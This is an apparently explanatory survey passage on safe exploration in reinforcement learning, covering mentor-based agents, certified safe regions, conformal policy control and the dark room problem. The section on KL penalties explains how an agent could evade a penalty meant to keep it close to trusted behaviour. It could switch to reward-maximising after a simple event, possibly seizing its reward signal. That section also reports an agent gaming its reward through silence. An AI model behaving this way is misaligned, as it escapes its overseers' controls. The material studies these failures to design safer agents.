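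3. The robot never makes a fifth descent, so it gets the same data in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, a value of 1 is available every time the robot reaches the landing, but by No Heaven its own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap never closes, so the robot isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the premise. It must therefore drive down the stairs infinitely often.
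5. If each descent destroys the robot with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving N descents is at most (1 − ε)^N, which tends to zero. With ε at 1%, the chance is below 0.7% after 500 descents.

The proof extends this argument to plans of several moves, one move at a time. A similar theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but only for opportunities that recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

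The second environment is absurd, and the argument works only because the agent has to succeed there too. An agent that gives such environments little weight can stop exploring. This is why AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but with 50% probability that time never comes. At the start, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed trial at step 100, the probability that the time never comes is 102/103, and another trial is worth at most 0.455. The agent then stops for good, like Rothschild's shop. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues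 consider stopping reasonable.

### How ergodicity hides the problem

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. Every mistake is then reversible, and an agent that tries everything loses only time. Cohen and colleagues compare this with assuming that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that assumes bell-curve noise often fails only slightly when the noise is a little different, but one that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically in a real building, because the assumption rules out catastrophes.

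The way researchers score an agent can also hide the problem. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses relative to some comparison policy. Plaut and colleagues object to versions that compare the two from the states the agent has reached, because an agent in Hell then has no further regret. They instead run the agent and the comparison policy separately from the same start. If the comparison policy goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1. Asymptotic optimality is the more lenient standard, yet an agent that meets it is still doomed.

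### Mentee, an agent that lets a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. At each step it either takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs or lets a mentor choose. The mentor, such as a human operator, does not have to be an expert at the task but should avoid whatever the designers fear.

The probability of deferring depends on how much Mentee expects to learn. For every number of steps m, it calculates how far its beliefs about the environment and about the mentor's policy would shift, on average, if the mentor acted for m steps. The measure of this shift is the KL divergence between the beliefs afterwards and the beliefs before, written V(m, k) when the calculation starts from k steps ago. The probability of deferring is

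Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) V(m, k)},

where k runs from 0 to m − 1 and η sets the strength of exploration. The weights add up to 1. Because the formula includes recent values of the expected gain, the mentor has a reasonable chance of staying in control for a whole stretch of m steps, which may be necessary to reveal something.

If Mentee's horizon is bounded and its initial beliefs give some probability to the true environment and the mentor's true policy, then its probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero, and in the limit its value is at least the mentor's. The probability of deferring tends to zero because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can't gain the infinite information that deferring at a fixed rate forever would give it. Its predictions about the mentor's policy therefore become accurate, and it would switch to that policy if its own kept doing worse.

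These guarantees make exploration as safe as the mentor, but they don't cover the rest of Mentee's behaviour. A wrong generalisation could still send it down the stairs while it is trying to collect reward rather than exploring. Its performance guarantee also starts from its current position, which Plaut and colleagues criticise as too lenient.

Cohen and colleagues ran a small experiment on a ten-by-ten grid. Reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start, and each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where all the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. The result shows that an agent can outperform a weak mentor,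 but real mentors rarely know every trap, as this one did.

### Who should do the exploring

When Cohen presented the paper online, he summed up his attitude as "exploration isn't safe", so a person or another trusted party should do it for the agent. One reader asked why not simply build agents like AIXI, which explore only when it seems worthwhile. Cohen replied that whether exploring seems worthwhile depends entirely on the agent's initial beliefs. Almost any policy is optimal under some set of beliefs that covers all computable environments, so this kind of optimality puts little limit on how much an agent explores.

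Another objection was that people don't need to try everything, because they know that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. Cohen accepted that such knowledge helps but argued that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. A third critic agreed that an agent can't avoid every violation without a mentor who already knows how, but thought some exploration could still be safe. For example, people try new foods without knowing whether they will like them, but are confident that the food won't poison them.

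The food example is compatible with the theorem. A person who tries only foods that are almost certainly harmless gives up any guarantee of finding the best food in every possible world, and the exploration needed for that guarantee is fatal. The critic's proposal requires a model that can be confident about harm while uncertain about reward, and the theorem doesn't show how to obtain one.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued that the safety of exploration depends on what produces it. With epsilon-greedy exploration, designers can consider the policy and the random moves separately. If the policy is safe without the random moves, they only need an environment that tolerates such moves on average. Designers can't separate the two when a single trained network both explores and pursues reward. Hubinger also pointed out that an agent explores to pursue the goal it has already learned.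 Suppose training taught it to find a green arrow when the designers wanted it to reach the end of the maze. Exploring a larger maze will make it better at finding arrows, but it has no reason to test whether arrows were the right goal.

The critic with the food example distinguished exploration within an episode, which the policy controls, from exploration across training episodes, which a human-designed algorithm usually controls through random moves or an entropy bonus. Hubinger accepted the distinction and restated his concern as how to make exploration across episodes less harmful. Another participant expected the boundary between episodes to disappear eventually, as it does for a robot that keeps learning while it works. If the argument is right, a robot could explore without falling and still become better at the wrong task, but the argument was conceptual and came without experiments.

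### Stronger guarantees from mentors

Plaut and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns from unfamiliar states by asking a mentor for help, whereas the penalties described so far would keep the agent away from them. At each step, a standard learning algorithm proposes an action. If the agent has no record of the mentor taking that action in a sufficiently similar state, it asks for help and records the new state and the mentor's choice.

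The agent's regret and its number of questions provably both grow more slowly than time, even when errors are irreversible and the number of states is infinite. Regret is measured against a separate run of the mentor, so the agent can't achieve low regret by ending up in Hell. The proof assumes that what the mentor does in one state works nearly as well in similar states, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly.

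The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a state. For a million steps, ignoring constants, this gives about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 534,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that starting with recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

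*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) extends the protection to the agent's own reward-seeking. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore believes it could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random for stretches of exploration. The probability that a stretch begins is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

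The agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on a number of steps that grows roughly as T^(2/3). The safety theorem covers any event E that a short program can recognise. If that program is K bits long and L is at least 2^(K+C) for a fixed constant C, the agent's own policy never causes E until a mentor has done so. Each additional bit in the program doubles this minimum L.

The protection prevents good events as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that if an outcome requires better performance than the mentors can achieve, the agent can't achieve it either. This proves that a strong enough aversion to novelty stops an agent from discovering simple new things by itself. The agent is also impossible to compute exactly, and it might build a successor without these constraints.

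### Why a KL penalty may not exclude bad novel behaviour

When no mentor is available, a designer might record how trusted people behave, train a model to predict their behavior, and use a KL penalty to discourage the agent from departing from that model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can fail even when the model's inference from its data is perfect.

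One weakness follows from the definition of KL divergence. Suppose the trusted person never drives down the stairs, but the predictor can't be certain of this and gives driving down them a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that copies the predictor exactly, and so drives down the stairs one time in a thousand, has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the person.

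The theorem covers agents that try to amplify such small probabilities. The predictor is a weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses about how the person behaves, with more weight on those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event E occurs and predicts reward-maximizing behavior afterwards. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the second hypothesis starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Data from before E cannot change this ratio, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until then. After E, the agent can switch to near-optimal pursuit of reward for the rest of its life while diverging from the predictor by at most Δ bits in total.

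If Δ is 30, the predictor may give the switch a probability of only about one in a billion. A penalty of two points per bit then takes at most 60 points from the agent, however much reward it collects afterwards. Δ is small when E and the reward function are both simple to describe. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extremely slowly.

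The switch is harmful only if getting near-maximal reward is harmful, for instance because the agent can do so by taking control of its reward signal. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is plausible for very capable agents, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

An experiment with the language model Mixtral tested part of the argument. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and was rewarded for positive replies from the student, as scored by another model. Unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's part and served as the reference policy. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or word fragments).

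The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and mutual silence therefore reliably earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its divergence budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the original model's conversations above the agent's 85% of the time for the smaller budget and 89% for the larger. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty messages were at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that designers monitor the total divergence.

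Silence was bad teaching but not a catastrophe. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can diverge from the reference policy once to enter a simple pattern, then stay in it with little further divergence. The theorem also requires that the best policies for a reward be simple to describe, which the experiment doesn't confirm. It does show that staying close to a varied reference policy doesn't necessarily keep behaviour varied.

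### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

The proposed remedy replaces the predictor's average with a minimum. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The table shows an invented example for a robot on the landing, with three equally plausible hypotheses.

| | Corridor | Wait | Stairs |
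|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Hypothesis C | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0 |

Taking the average gives the stairs a 5% probability, which the agent can amplify, while taking the minimum gives them zero. The minimums add up to 0.75, so the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.25. If the set contains the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person. The probability of asking for help tends to zero over time.

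Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a critic objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another participant answered that if we can extrapolate rewards to a new situation, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The reply was that rewards extrapolate further, since we can recognise a cure for malaria even if it involves steps we would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues partly concede the point, as they expect their approach to allow decent superhuman performance but not the best possible.

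### Conformal Policy Control

In *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), the designer sets an acceptable average loss α, such as a 20% rate of violations, and the method calculates how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. A designer can't infer from the weight of a KL penalty how often the new policy will cause harm.

It limits the departure with a cap c. For each action, it takes the smaller of the new policy's probability and c times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here is an invented example:

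| Action | Safe policy | New policy | Combined, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Side door | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Landing | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

With a cap of 0.1 the result is the safe policy, and with a cap of 60 it is the new one.

To choose the cap, the method uses recorded actions of the safe policy and the loss from each. It weights each record by how much more or less likely the action is under the combined policy than under the safe one, which gives an estimate of the combined policy's average loss. It then adds an imaginary record with the worst possible loss, to allow for the unknown next action. It raises the cap from the smallest value and keeps the last one before the estimate exceeds α. Picking the largest cap whose estimate is within α would favour policies whose risk was underestimated by chance. In later rounds, the method also uses records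 from the combined policies.

The expected loss is then at most α + max(α, B − α) × s, where B is the largest possible loss and s measures the relative change in the chosen cap when one record changes. With α at 0.2, B at 1 and s at 0.05, the limit is 0.24. The proof assumes that the safe policy meets α, that situations keep arising with the same frequencies, and that every policy gives some probability to every action the others might take. It also requires exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues approximate in practice because they require too much computation.

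The guarantee is an average over situations and data sets, so the risk in a particular corridor may be much higher. It also doesn't suit a hazard that must never occur, because with α at zero the imaginary record alone exceeds the limit and the method returns the safe policy unchanged.

In one experiment, a program chose which records to learn from in three data sets covering robot arm movements, aircraft wing sections and healthcare use. The method kept the violation rate at the 20% target while prediction error fell, sometimes below the error without the constraint. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its proposals became infeasible. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

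These experiments involve no physical danger, since an infeasible sequence uses up only one evaluation, but they show that staying out of the forbidden region can improve learning when that region contains little of use.

### Neither exploring without limit nor copying is enough

Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that a general-purpose agent cannot both explore until no better alternative could remain and stay intact wherever destruction remains possible. Copying a trusted policy doesn't solve this problem, because a perfect copy performs no better than the original, and an agent that improves on an imperfect copy can exploit the copy's errors.

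The methods that do better rely on information the agent couldn't have safely discovered by itself, such as a mentor's choices, a known safe policy with a tolerable failure rate, or a reliable measure of similarity between states. An agent that knows enough about how similar states behave may not need a mentor for every new state, because measurements inside a safe region can prove that some nearby states are safe too.

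## Proofs that a safe region can be enlarged from inside

A robot can enlarge a safe region from inside by starting in a few states it knows to be safe, measuring how safe they are, and using the results to certify some of their neighbours. It then moves to those neighbours and repeats the process. The *certified safe set* contains the states that can be proved safe from the data and the stated assumptions. Several algorithms provably enlarge this set without leaving it, provided that safety doesn't change too abruptly from one state to the next.

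### A line of cells

Suppose a corridor is a line of cells, each with a *safety value* that the robot can measure by standing there. A cell is safe if its value is at least 0. The robot starts at cell 0, which it knows to be safe, and assumes that the value changes by at most L from one cell to the next, an assumption called *Lipschitz continuity*. If the robot measures a value r, then a cell d steps away has a value of at least r − Ld, so the robot can certify that cell as safe if r − Ld is at least 0.

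A value of 3 therefore certifies the next three cells as safe if the assumed slope is 1, but only the next cell if the slope is 3. A value of 2 with a slope of 3 certifies none, because the next cell could have a value of −1.

Suppose these are the true values, with a staircase at cell 10:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety value | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

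The true maximum slope is 1. A robot that assumes this slope certifies cells 1 to 3 from cell 0, cells 4 and 5 from cell 3, and cells 6 to 9 from cell 5. It finds every safe cell and never enters the staircase. A robot that assumes a slope of 2 gets as far as cell 8. A robot that assumes a slope of 3 certifies cell 1, then cell 2, and then halts, although the next seven cells are safe. Further measurements don't help, because cell 2's true value is 2.

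If the measurements are noisy, the robot has to use the lowest plausible value. A reading of 3 that could be wrong by 1 counts as 2. Averaging repeated readings reduces the error, so returning to a familiar cell can be useful, but only until the robot knows that cell's value precisely.

### Keeping a way back

The robot in the corridor can always turn round, but one on rough ground may get stuck in a crater. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. The paper represents the robot's belief about which moves will work as probabilities over possible worlds. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if, when an operator recalls the robot at a random time, some return policy would bring it home with probability at least δ.

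Checking this condition exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Moldovan and Abbeel proved this by turning a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a map. In 3SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". The robot's way home passes through one stage per clause. Each stage has three exits, one for each term of the clause, and an exit works only if its term is true. The robot treats every combination of truth values as equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home if and only if at least one combination satisfies every clause. A fast way to decide whether the trip is safe would therefore also be a fast way to solve 3SAT.

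The shortcut of averaging the possible worlds into one can make a dangerous trip look safe. Suppose the way back crosses a square of unknown height, which the robot can climb in four out of five equally likely cases. Its true chance of returning is 80%, because if the square is too high, trying again won't help. In the averaged world, each attempt has an 80% chance of success, so the robot can keep trying and is certain to return.

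Moldovan and Abbeel keep the averaged world but subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each move. If a move either always works or never does, and the probability that it always works is q, the penalty is 2q(1 − q). When q is 0.8, the penalty is 0.32 per attempt. The robot needs 1.25 attempts on average in the averaged world, so the total penalty is 0.4. The estimated chance of return is 1 − 0.4, or 60%, below the true 80%.

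They proved that the corrected estimate is never higher than the true probability, so a policy that passes the stricter test is safe. The test is also tractable, because standard optimisation methods can find the best return policy and then the best exploration policy that meets the limit. However, the stricter test makes the robot reject some trips that are safe enough.

In a small grid world with this layout, a robot required to return with certainty avoided the doubtful square, even though much unseen ground lay beyond it, while a robot with a lower δ entered it. In another grid world, the robot at first avoided a move because it had not found a way back, then made the move after seeing more of the map.

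A larger simulation used height data from a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much each rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as the fall in entropy of its height model.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
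|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than half as much as the rover under the strictest limit. The rover under the strictest limit learned only about a fifth as much as the one under the loosest limit. These figures come from one map, and a mission that can't replace its rover would be unlikely to accept a 30% chance of losing it.

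### Going where uncertainty is greatest

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) simplifies the problem by assuming that the robot knows exactly where each move leads and is uncertain only about the safety value of each state. The robot can then check for a way back with a simple search on a map.

Their algorithm, SafeMDP, estimates safety values with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each state a mean and a standard deviation and updates both after nearby measurements. SafeMDP uses these to calculate a range of plausible safety values for each state, then applies the rule from the line of cells to the lower end of that range. It also requires that the robot can reach the new state in one step from the certified set and return through states that pass the safety test.

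The algorithm then has to choose which certified state to measure next. On the line, with a slope of at most 1 and an exact reading of 3 at cell 0, the value must lie between 2 and 4 at cell 1, between 1 and 5 at cell 2, and between 0 and 6 at cell 3. A robot that prefers familiar cells returns to cell 0, reads 3 again, learns nothing new and never certifies a fifth cell. A robot that follows the same safety rule but prefers the most uncertain certified cell goes to cell 3, reads 2 and certifies two more cells.

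Choosing states by uncertainty alone is inefficient on a larger map, because measurements at many uncertain states couldn't extend the certified set. SafeMDP therefore chooses only among *expanders*, states where the most favourable plausible reading would certify at least one new state. It takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain expander. It stops when no expanders remain or when it has estimated every expander's value to within a chosen accuracy.

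Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the robot never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it has also certified everything that any algorithm could certify from the same start at the chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that:

- the starting states are safe, and the robot can travel between them without leaving the set;
- the designer knows the maximum slope and a bound on how irregular the safety function is;
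- the measurement noise averages zero and has a known bound.

The proof also requires very wide ranges. After 100 measurements, with an allowed failure probability of 5%, its formula puts the ends of each range more than 360 standard deviations from the mean, assuming the measurements can provide at least one nat of information. With ranges that wide, the method would probably certify almost nothing as safe in practice. In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues used a fixed setting equivalent to about 1.4 standard deviations by the same formula. Like Moldovan and Abbeel's method, this aims at safety for each step rather than for the whole run, so small risks can add up, as they do with random moves beside the stairs.

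In a test on a 120-by-70-metre Martian map with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds of measurement and stayed out of the crater. A version that didn't check for a way back got stuck almost at once. Random exploration and a version that ignored the safety limit each attempted an unsafe move. A version that went to the most uncertain safe place without considering expanders stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.

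### When the robot doesn't know where its actions lead

The staircase in the corridor stays in the same place whatever policy the robot follows, but for a robot that balances a pole, safety depends on the policy, because a good controller can recover from a tilt that a poor one can't. How the pole will respond may also be uncertain. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues extended the approach to such systems in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). They define the safe region as the *region of attraction* of the current policy, the set of states from which that policy keeps the system inside the region and eventually returns it to its target.

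They find this region with a *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If the policy lowers v at every step from every state with v ≤ c, the system stays within that region and settles at the target. The robot has only a statistical model of its dynamics, so the method requires v to fall even for the worst plausible next state. A computer can check this only at grid points, so v must fall by an extra margin, proportional to the grid spacing, to cover the states between them.

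Exploratory actions may raise v, provided that the next state is certain to stay inside the safe region. Suppose v = x² and c = 4, so the region runs from x = −2 to x = 2. From x = 1, the robot may try an action that could take it anywhere between 1.5 and 1.8, but not one that could take it to 2.1. In the first case v would be at most 3.24, and the policy could then bring the robot back. Among the permitted combinations of state and action, the robot measures the one with the most uncertain outcome. This improves the model, which may allow a policy with a larger safe region.

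Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the robot never leaves the true region of attraction. After a finite number of measurements, it certifies at least as much of that region as an ideal learner that starts with the same information but knows the outcomes inside the region to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, bounded noise, a suitable Lyapunov function, an initial policy that is safe in some small region, and the ability to drive the system to any state in the certified region to take a measurement.

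Finding the policy with the largest safe region is intractable, so the practical version improves a neural network policy step by step and then calculates where the resulting policy is safe. This version keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee, so a robot using it could remain safe without ever enlarging its region.

In the one simulated test, the algorithm enlarged the safe region. The task was to balance an inverted pendulum with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction, so the first policy pushed too weakly and was safe only near the upright position. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still lay inside the true safe region, and the pendulum never fell. As in the SafeMDP experiments, the ranges were narrower than the proof requires. The algorithm's grid also becomes unmanageable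 with more than a few variables, as do the tables of beliefs in dual control. Later algorithms such as ActSafe and SOOPER use learned neural-network models to handle larger systems.

### Stopping when nothing outside could be better

Certifying every safe state can waste time if the task needs only a few of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) splits the work into two phases, first enlarging the certified set and then collecting reward inside it. An early-stopping rule, ES², determines when to switch.

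The rule uses a pessimistic set of certified states and an optimistic set of every state that might still turn out to be safe. The algorithm assigns certified states the lowest plausible reward and all other states in the optimistic set the highest. It then calculates the best policy under these assumptions. If that policy stays within the certified set, the robot stops enlarging the set.

For example, suppose every certified cell yields at least 5 points a step and no other cell could yield more than 4. The robot should stay, even on the assumptions most favourable to leaving. If one uncertified cell could yield 8, the robot would continue exploring, unless the cell was so far away that discounting cancelled the gain. The robot in the hot stove example relied on average scores, whereas ES² would have compared the highest plausible score of the new route with the lowest plausible score of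 the old one.

Wachi and Sui proved that a robot that stops this way still gets close to the best reward available within the safe region. The proof assumes a known safe starting state, a known maximum slope, known transitions, and safety and reward functions that are regular enough to model with Gaussian processes.

They compared several algorithms on a 40-by-30 grid of Martian terrain, scoring each by its total reward relative to that of a rover that knew all rewards and hazards in advance. Their algorithm scored 0.78 with ES² and 0.49 without this early stopping. SafeMDP, which ignores reward, scored 0.34. None took an unsafe action. Much of the gain came from spending less time on exploration that the task didn't need. A variant that also considers how likely each uncertified state is to be safe scored 0.81, but it has no proof of near-optimal reward.

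### Stopping when the data can prove nothing more

Expansion can also end because of what the robot assumes, as it did at cell 2 on the line. Yang and colleagues describe this end point as an equilibrium. Their algorithm, Safe Equilibrium Exploration, works with a model that lists every next state that could follow each action. It alternates between two steps:

1. Find the largest feasible zone in which every listed outcome is acceptable.
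2. Measure everything in that zone, then remove from the model any outcome, inside or outside the zone, that conflicts with the measurements or the assumed maximum slope.

Removing possible outcomes from the model can only enlarge the safe zone, and a larger zone provides more data for removing outcomes. Yang and colleagues proved that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less precise, and that, with finitely many states and actions, the process reaches an equilibrium after a finite number of rounds. The zone is then the largest that the model allows, and the model is as precise as data from the zone can make it. States outside the zone may still be safe, but the robot can't prove it without further knowledge.

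The second step is also NP-hard to carry out exactly. The practical version removes only outcomes that are easy to rule out, so it is still safe but may stop earlier.

Their simplest test shows that the result can depend sharply on the assumed slope. The robot controls the acceleration of an object on a line and must keep the object's position and speed within limits. The true maximum slope of the dynamics is 1.73.

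| Assumed slope | Share of the true feasible zone found | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% | 8 |
| 1.90 | 100% | 10 |
| 2.00 | 1.08% | 2 |
| 2.50 | 0.84% | 1 |

An overestimate of 10% added two rounds, while one of 16% stopped almost all exploration. The amount of initial knowledge had a similar threshold. When the robot began with a model that was exact only within a distance of 1 of its resting state, it found 0.44% of the zone. When that distance was 2, it found the whole zone. Making the initial model up to five times as uncertain elsewhere added only three rounds.

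The threshold depends on the task. With a simulated pendulum, the algorithm found 52% of the true zone under its standard settings. Yang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the missing 48% was impossible to certify or their approximation had stopped too soon. When the assumed slope rose from 3 to 4, the algorithm found 9%. With a simulated unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle, it found 96%.

### A cheaper estimate with a permanent error

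The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, September 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of measurements taken within a fixed distance λ. A new measurement affects only the cells within that distance, so each update takes the same time however much data the robot already has. The algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, otherwise follows Wachi and Sui's two phases.

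The average mixes each cell's value with those of its neighbours, which can differ from it by up to Lλ. More data reduces the error from noise but not the error from this mixing. On the line, with a slope of 1 and a λ of 1, an estimate of 3 always counts as 2 and certifies two cells instead of three. An estimate below 2 can't certify even the next cell, however often the robot measures.

The safety proof requires a safe starting set, a known maximum slope and a known bound on the noise, but no separate bound on the irregularity of the safety function. Murali and colleagues also proved that exploration ends after finitely many steps and that the final policy is close to the best one within the safe region. The permanent error limits how tight this guarantee can be. With their settings of L = 0.08 and λ = 1, the guaranteed upper limit on the loss is always more than 0.16 points of reward per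 step.

On Martian terrain, Murali and colleagues' CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 for Wachi and Sui's algorithm, and its final policy earned a mean reward of 0.98, compared with 0.57. It entered no unsafe states, while the older algorithm entered one. Murali and colleagues changed the older algorithm's settings to reproduce its earlier results, so the violation may be due to those settings. They also report 1,979 certified states for their method and 674 for the older one, but their 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 cells, so this comparison is unreliable. The new method needs more measurements because it enlarges the safe set more cautiously, so it is a better choice when computing time is limited and measurements are easy to take.

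### When an assumption is wrong

A wrong assumption can cause harm or stop learning, depending on the direction of the error.

| Assumption | Too optimistic | Too cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | It includes an unsafe state, which the robot may enter before measuring anything | It is too small to certify any neighbour |
| Maximum slope | The robot certifies unsafe states | Expansion halts, and more data doesn't help |
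| Noise bound | The plausible range misses the true value, so the robot may certify unsafe states | The robot needs more measurements |

On the line of cells, a robot that assumes a slope of 0.5 and reads 4 at cell 5 certifies the next eight cells, including the staircase. A robot that assumes the correct slope but ignores noise can make the same mistake. If it reads 2 at cell 8, where the true value is 1, it certifies cell 10.

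Yang and colleagues point out that a model can be wrong about what will happen and still keep the robot safe, as long as the worst case it predicts is at least as bad as what actually happens. This gives designers a reason to overestimate the slope, but a modest overestimate can end exploration almost immediately.

Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high estimate of the slope and lowering it until the robot finds a reasonable zone, but never going below the true slope. When the true slope is unknown, they suggest estimating it from recorded data by repeatedly drawing samples, noting the steepest change in each and fitting a statistical distribution to these maxima. But a robot can safely record data only on ground it has already certified, and the steepest change may lie just beyond it. On an office floor, for example, every slope the robot can measure is gentle until it reaches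 the edge of the stairs. The designer therefore needs other information, such as a building plan or the physics of the machine, to choose a slope that is both safe and low enough for the robot to keep learning.

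## Simulations in which familiar states are rewarded

The methods that enlarge a safe region need facts supplied from outside, such as a safe starting set and a maximum slope. A reward for familiar states needs neither, but in a static world an agent maximises it by standing still. Neuroscientists and philosophers know this difficulty well. Under an influential theory of the brain, animals minimise surprise, but real animals don't stand still.

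### The dark room problem

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the *free-energy principle*, which holds that living things act to keep their long-run surprise low. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise. A dark, silent room offers almost no surprise, so the theory seems to predict that animals will find one and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

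Friston, the physicist, answered that surprise depends on a model. The entropy of the sensations alone, H(s), is low in a dark room. Organisms instead minimise H(s|m), their average surprise given a model m. This model includes their bodies and inherited expectations as well as what they have learned. Most animals expect a varied world, so a dark room surprises them and they leave. Cave animals stay because they have a different model.

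Thornton, the information theorist, objected that minimising surprise allows almost any behaviour. He imagined four camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline, and another does nothing. A third wanders off and films a tartan flag. The fourth recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees.

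Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, also argued that hunger doesn't solve the problem, because hunger in a dark room is highly predictable. They quoted the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagined lying there with his eyes shut: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". They agreed that an agent would leave if it predicted that it doesn't linger in dark rooms. But they thought this explanation was either false, because people may make no such prediction, or trivially true, because a suitable prediction could explain any behaviour.

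Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) replied in *Controlled Optimism* by treating goals as predictions that the agent holds with high confidence. An animal that confidently predicts a full stomach can make the prediction true by eating. In a second reply, *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argued that an agent that minimises surprise over a long period has to be curious now, because what it learns outside the room will improve its later predictions. They pointed to *expected free energy*, which extends free energy to future actions and includes a term that favours gaining information.

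In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone responded that whether a prediction counts as optimistic depends on what the agent wants, although the theory was supposed to replace wants with predictions. They also asked how long the long run is: a day, a lifetime or the history of a species.

### The replies change the objective

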